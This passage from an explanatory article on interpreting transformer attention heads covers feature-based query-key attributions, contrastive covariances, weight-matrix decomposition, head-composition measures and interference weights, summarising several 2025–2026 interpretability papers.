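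After the first layer, the stream at each position contains much more than the token's embedding. In GPT-2 small, the input to a head in the sixth layer is a sum of 67 vectors: the token embedding, the position embedding, and the outputs of 60 heads and five feed-forward layers. An attention score multiplies two such sums, which gives 4,489 terms, and the query-key table describes only the term that pairs the two token embeddings. The output-value table likewise describes only what the head does with the token embedding. The token embedding may still matter a great deal in later layers, as the success of MAPS there suggests, but the tables can't show when it does.

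### Query-key attributions

One remedy is to express the stream in terms of features instead of tokens. A sparse autoencoder trained on the stream writes the vector at position $j$ as

$$x_j = \sum_g \alpha_{jg}\, d_g + \beta + \varepsilon_j ,$$

where $d_g$ is the direction of feature $g$, $\alpha_{jg}$ is how active the feature is at that position, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon_j$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, substitute this sum for both vectors in the attention score. Leaving out position encodings and normalisation, the result is

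$$\sqrt{d_h}\, s_{ij} = \sum_{f,g} \alpha_{if}\,\alpha_{jg}\; d_f^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_g \;+\; \text{terms containing } \beta \text{ or } \varepsilon .$$

Each query-key attribution is the product of two feature activations, which depend on the text, and a fixed number, $d_f^\top W_Q^\top W_K d_g$. These fixed numbers form a feature table, which is the query-key table with feature directions in place of token embeddings. For the 10 million features that HeadVis uses, the table would have 100 trillion entries per head. But only a small fraction of the features are active at any one position, so one can calculate the attributions for a particular pair of positions and sort them by size.

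Kamath and colleagues used this method to find out how Haiku answers "yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow, and "no" when the colour is red. Two groups of heads attend from the colour word to "banana". The main terms in their scores pair a colour feature with a banana feature:

| Feature pair | Effect on the score in "concordance" heads | Effect on the score in "discordance" heads |
|---|---|---|
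| yellow, banana | raises it | lowers it |
| red, banana | lowers it | raises it |

The concordance heads then write features that lead to "yes", and the discordance heads write features that lead to "no". To test this, Kamath and colleagues added a "red" feature to the query input of these heads and subtracted a "yellow" one, while leaving "yellow" in the text. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed to "no". Changing "no" to "yes" took a larger intervention. They suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, whereas one discordance head may be enough to reject it.

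The same heads respond to whether 18 + 5 = 23 is correct. In both tasks, Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model computes the right answer and then compares it with the stated one. The two kinds of head can also be told apart without any features, because the eigenvalues of the query-key product are mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads. Elhage and colleagues apply the same idea to the output-value table to test for copying.

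The concordance heads have the signs we would expect from pointwise mutual information, since yellow and bananas appear together more often than red and bananas. The discordance heads have the opposite signs. A proper comparison with pointwise mutual information would need the sizes of the entries and counts of how often each pair of features is active in the same text.

The head that attends from "Ivory" to "a" also reverses an association. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities is foreign. The country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others in 98% of cases. They then compared query vectors for countries with key vectors for cities, after subtracting the means:

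| | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Country and its own cities, in the residual stream | 0.17 |
| Country's query and the keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
| Country's query and the keys of other cities | 0.01 |

Countries and their own cities are already similar in the residual stream, and the query and key weights turn that similarity into a negative score. So a head's scores may clearly reflect which things belong together but have the opposite sign to an association table. This pattern explains only part of the head's behaviour, since many of the texts on which the head is most active don't fit the pattern, and some aren't about places.

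### From single scores to general rules

Several unrelated terms often contribute to the same score. When a text has mentioned "Aunt Mary Sue" and now repeats "Aunt Mary", Haiku predicts "Sue". Part of the score comes from a query-side feature for "Mary" and a key-side feature for the token after "Mary". Another part comes from query-side and key-side features for the names of aunts and uncles. The cross terms between these two pairs are small, so no single pair of directions can describe the interaction. The constant on the query side also contributes, which gives these heads a general tendency to attend to names.

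Other heads can hide the effect of an intervention. In a similar text about an Aunt Sally, Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of the relevant heads, and Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other aunts' names. They had to do this in 3% to 10% of the model's heads, but in fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of all the other heads, probably because those heads normally compensate.

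Features can also make it easy to describe a head whose token scores are unreadable. One head that Luger and colleagues examined attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", in a poem with no earlier "gleam". The largest term pairs a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. A token table could show the copying done by the output-value product, but it could easily miss the sound matching done by the query-key product.

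A list of terms explains one score in one text, but the general rule may be different. Haiku's tokeniser splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and one early-layer head attends from the second part to the first. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in turn, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, although the features in individual examples suggest that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. The same head also joins pieces of long words and attends from one line break to an earlier one, so even a correct rule for years would describe only one of its three known behaviours.

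Attributions are also incomplete where the autoencoder fails to capture part of the activations. Kamath and colleagues wanted to know how Haiku recognises the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, but the relevant inputs lay in the error terms, which have no interpretation. The method explains attention scores, not attention weights, so finding out why a head gave little weight to the other positions means inspecting their scores as well.

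### Contrastive covariances

A sparse autoencoder offers features that it found without reference to any particular head. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from the head's own queries and keys instead. They choose a property, such as belonging to the category a prompt asks about, and collect keys $k^+$ from tokens that have it and keys $k^-$ from tokens that don't. They then calculate

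$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{+\top}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{-\top}\big] .$$

Suppose queries and keys have two coordinates. The first is 1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and the second carries something unrelated, whose product averages 0.3 whether or not the categories match. The two averages are then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix},$$

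and their difference has a single nonzero entry, 2, in the top left corner. The unrelated coordinate has cancelled. In general, the singular vectors of $\Delta C$ give the directions that carry the property among the queries and among the keys. The number of large singular values shows how many dimensions the property occupies. Lee and colleagues count as many as they need to capture 99% of the sum of their squares.

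The method was checked on single heads trained on artificial data with two hidden variables of known dimension. It found the correct dimensions as long as both variables fitted into the head together. When they didn't, the head compressed them into shared dimensions, and the method could no longer separate them.

In Llama 3.1-8B, the method was applied to heads that attend to the members of a requested category in a list. Each of five categories, including fruits, animals and vehicles, took up one dimension. Exchanging two keys' coordinates in this five-dimensional space moved much of the attention from one item to the other, far more than the same exchange in a random five-dimensional space. Some attention stayed where it was, so these heads also use information that the five dimensions don't contain.

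Another experiment used prompts that place nine objects in nine boxes and then ask which box holds one of them, such as the jam. A head can find the right box from the jam's position in the list or from the word "jam" itself. To isolate the word, Lee and colleagues compared each prompt with a copy that replaced "jam" with "pen" and kept the order unchanged. Order usually took up two or three dimensions and the word's identity nine or ten. Exchanging both sets of coordinates moved most of the attention to a different box, while exchanging either set alone moved less.

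The score is linear in the query, so splitting the query into three parts also splits the score:

$$s_{ij} = s_{ij}^{\text{order}} + s_{ij}^{\text{word}} + s_{ij}^{\text{rest}} .$$

The last term is the part of the score that the two properties don't explain. Lee and colleagues plot all three terms for one example prompt, where some of the score is unexplained, but they don't report how large this part is on average. In the plot, the order term gives some support to one wrong box and the word term to another, mistakes that the softmax would hide. If the dimensions for order and word overlap, the shared part counts towards order, because Lee and colleagues remove the order part of the query first.

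This method needs no trained dictionary of features, but the researcher has to know which property to test. It also uses queries and keys from a running model, so it describes how the weights act on the chosen prompts rather than everything they could do.

### Splitting the weight matrices

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose the weights themselves. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple components plus a small remainder:

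$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta .$$

Each component responds to one direction in its input, $v_c$, and writes one direction in its output, $u_c$. A matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind, so the training procedure searches for one in which only a few components matter for each token. A second network estimates which components matter at each position. Removing the others, fully or partly and in any combination, should leave the model's predictions unchanged. The procedure also searches for the combinations whose removal changes the predictions most, and adjusts the components to reduce that change.

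The model they decomposed has four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 components were in use, of which 205 mattered at an average position. Their tests of the decomposition gave these losses:

| Version of the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
| All components, without the remainder | 2.72 |
| Unimportant components removed in random proportions | 2.84 |
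| Unimportant components removed entirely | 2.94 |

The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the important components alone miss much of what it learned later. The decomposition is also only moderately robust to deliberate attack. When a 20-step search chose which unimportant components to remove, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such searches wouldn't necessarily be desirable.

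For attention, the decomposition gives a much smaller table than one over tokens or features. Each query and key component covers all the heads in a layer, and $u_c^h$ is the part of its output that belongs to head $h$. Leaving out the remainders, the query-key product of that head is

$$W_Q^{h\top} W_K^h = \sum_{c,\,c'} v_c \,\big(u_c^{h\top} u_{c'}^h\big)\, v_{c'}^\top .$$

The number in brackets shows how strongly query component $c$ interacts with key component $c'$ in this head. The second layer uses only 15 query components and 48 key components, so 720 such numbers describe each head at a given distance. The numbers change with distance because the model uses rotary positions. Whether a pair raises or lowers attention also depends on the signs of the components' activations, so Bushnaq and colleagues measure the usual signs on text.

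One query component and one key component in this layer are important at nearly every token, and their interaction is strongest at short distances. The interaction is largest in the head that attends most to the previous token, but it also appears in other heads. Removing the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that normally attend there, while removing any other query component had no distinguishable effect on this behaviour. Several heads therefore share a computation that looks like the speciality of one. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid calling this attention-head superposition, because superposition would require more computations than heads.

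Another query component responds to "is", "seems" and similar verbs. It interacts, mainly in one head, with two key components, one for "it" and one for "there", "here" and "it". Together they detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are", which affect what is likely to come next. The detector is crude, since the head also attends from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

A short explanation of a whole prediction can be misleading. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the components responsible and found six that gave "her" a probability of 0.895 by themselves. Their roles make sense, since some carry the information that a princess is female and others respond to "lost" and raise the probability of a pronoun. But when the researchers used a search to choose which of the remaining components to restore,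 and by how much, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 components still gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under such a search. The six components can produce the prediction, but they don't include whatever normally suppresses the alternatives.

### Which heads feed which

All these methods require running the model on text. If we want to know from the weights alone which earlier heads affect a later one, we can compare the directions the earlier head writes with the directions the later head reads. Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score for this purpose. For the earlier head's output-value product $W$ and the later head's query-key product $W'$, it is

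$$\frac{\lVert W' W \rVert_F}{\lVert W' \rVert_F \,\lVert W \rVert_F} ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This version measures the effect on the later head's keys. Transposing $W'$ gives the version for its queries, and using the later head's output-value product gives the version for its values.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that a few directions with large weights can dominate this score. Their projection kernel ignores the size of the weights. Let $U$ be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions the earlier head can write, and let $U'$ be the same for the directions the later head's queries, keys or values can read. The projection kernel is

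$$\lVert U^\top U' \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{m} \cos^2 \theta_m ,$$

where the $\theta_m$ are the angles between the two subspaces. If the subspaces share exactly five dimensions and are otherwise perpendicular, the result is 5. In GPT-2 small the maximum is 64, and two random subspaces score $64 \times 64/768$, or 5.3, on average.

Suppose the earlier head writes direction A with strength 10 and direction B with strength 1, and the later head reads two directions with strength 1 each.

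| The later head reads | Composition score | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.70 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.07 | 1 |

The projection kernel treats the two cases as equal, although the second head receives a signal only a tenth as strong. Ignoring this difference is an advantage only if the sizes of the weights don't reflect how much the connection matters.

For known circuits, the projection kernel seems to indicate which heads work together. In a two-layer model, an induction head depends on an earlier head that attends to the previous token. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the two strongest previous-token heads with the two strongest induction heads. The projection kernel was high when either previous-token head was paired with the strongest induction head, and low for the other pairs. The composition score was high for only one of those two pairs and was noisier overall.

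In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two measures was between 0.84 and 0.89 over all pairs of heads, but between −0.25 and 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% on either measure. The choice of measure therefore matters most for the pairs a researcher would investigate. The strongest connections according to the projection kernel included several from the circuit that copies the right name in sentences about two people. For example, a head that steers attention away from the repeated name scored high with the queries of a head that copies names. However, nearly all the strongest connections through values involved at least one head without a known function, and Yamagiwa and colleagues found these hard to interpret.

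A high score shows that one head could affect another, but whether it does so depends on the text, as in the Zambian example.

### Interference weights

Some large connections are never useful. A head with 64 dimensions can hold only 64 perpendicular key directions, so if it has to distinguish many more features, their keys will overlap. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.125 in magnitude, but among 10 million random directions, the closest to a given one has a similarity of about 0.6. A query that matches one feature will therefore also have sizeable scores with some unrelated features. If those features never occur in the same text as the query, the scores do no harm, and there is no training pressure to remove them. In a feature table, they look the same as connections that the model uses.

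Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, define an interference weight as a connection of this kind that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, four heads and no normalisation. They then replaced its feed-forward layer with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a network trained to imitate that layer using sparse features. Multiplying out the matrices gives about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and logits. Of these, 189 million are the entries of the four heads' query-key and output-value tables, extended to include positions.

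The clearest case of interference is outside the heads, in the direct path. The training text includes "ACETYLCHOLINE", and the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN". But the largest direct-path entry for "IN" is "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This model's direct path is therefore not a table of bigram log-probabilities, at least not for this entry. It doesn't have to be, because the heads and the feed-forward layer also receive the current token and can outweigh the direct path. Here the attention path scores "ely" highest, and the feed-forward path scores "ATION" highest. No path ranks "E" first, but all of them score it fairly high, so it has the highest total.

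To find such weights systematically, Turner and colleagues measure how much the loss changes when they remove one connection. Suppose an entry $w$ raises the logit of token $y$, to which the model gives probability $p$. Removing the entry changes the loss at that position by

$$\log\!\big(1 - p\,(1 - e^{-w})\big) ,$$

plus a further $w$ if $y$ is the token that actually follows. If $w$ is 2 and $p$ is 0.001, removing the entry lowers the loss by about 0.0009 whenever another token follows and raises it by nearly 2 when $y$ does. With $p$ the same every time, the entry is helpful if $y$ follows more than about once in 2,300 cases. An entry for a token that never follows can only be harmful, but the harm is slight as long as other parts of the model keep its probability low.

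Because this measurement is expensive for most connections, Turner and colleagues also use a cheaper estimate of how much a connection changes the predictions, for better or worse. For an entry in an output-value table it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[a^2\, p\,(1-p)\big] ,$$

where $a$ is the attention on the token concerned. This is the same approximation that relates small errors in the logits to extra loss. A large entry has little effect if the head rarely attends to the token or if the promoted token is never plausible when it does. For query-key entries, what matters is how the output for one position differs from the head's average output, as in the gradient that Oursland states.

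Sorting the direct-path entries for "IN" by this estimate moves "utions" far down the list. "T" comes first and "E" second, and the other top entries are also plausible endings in capitals. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, sorting barely changes the list because the largest entries already belong to pieces of Chinese characters. For one that responds to the ends of French and other European words, the largest entries promote Arabic script. Sorting moves these down, but some harmful entries remain near the top.

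Across the whole model, the connections with the strongest effects were overwhelmingly helpful, and harmful ones were common only among those with moderate effects. Turner and colleagues could remove the 70% of connections with the weakest estimated effects and raise the loss by only 0.01, or remove 85% and raise it by 0.07. Removing the same share of connections, chosen as the smallest by raw size, raised the loss much more. This is a reason for caution about methods such as MAPS, which use only the top of each column.

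Even a perfect filter would leave many connections to read. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6% lowered the loss on average, though many of these effects were too small to be statistically significant. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the connections provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million connections, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that different units, such as parts of speech or languages instead of single tokens, would give a shorter description.
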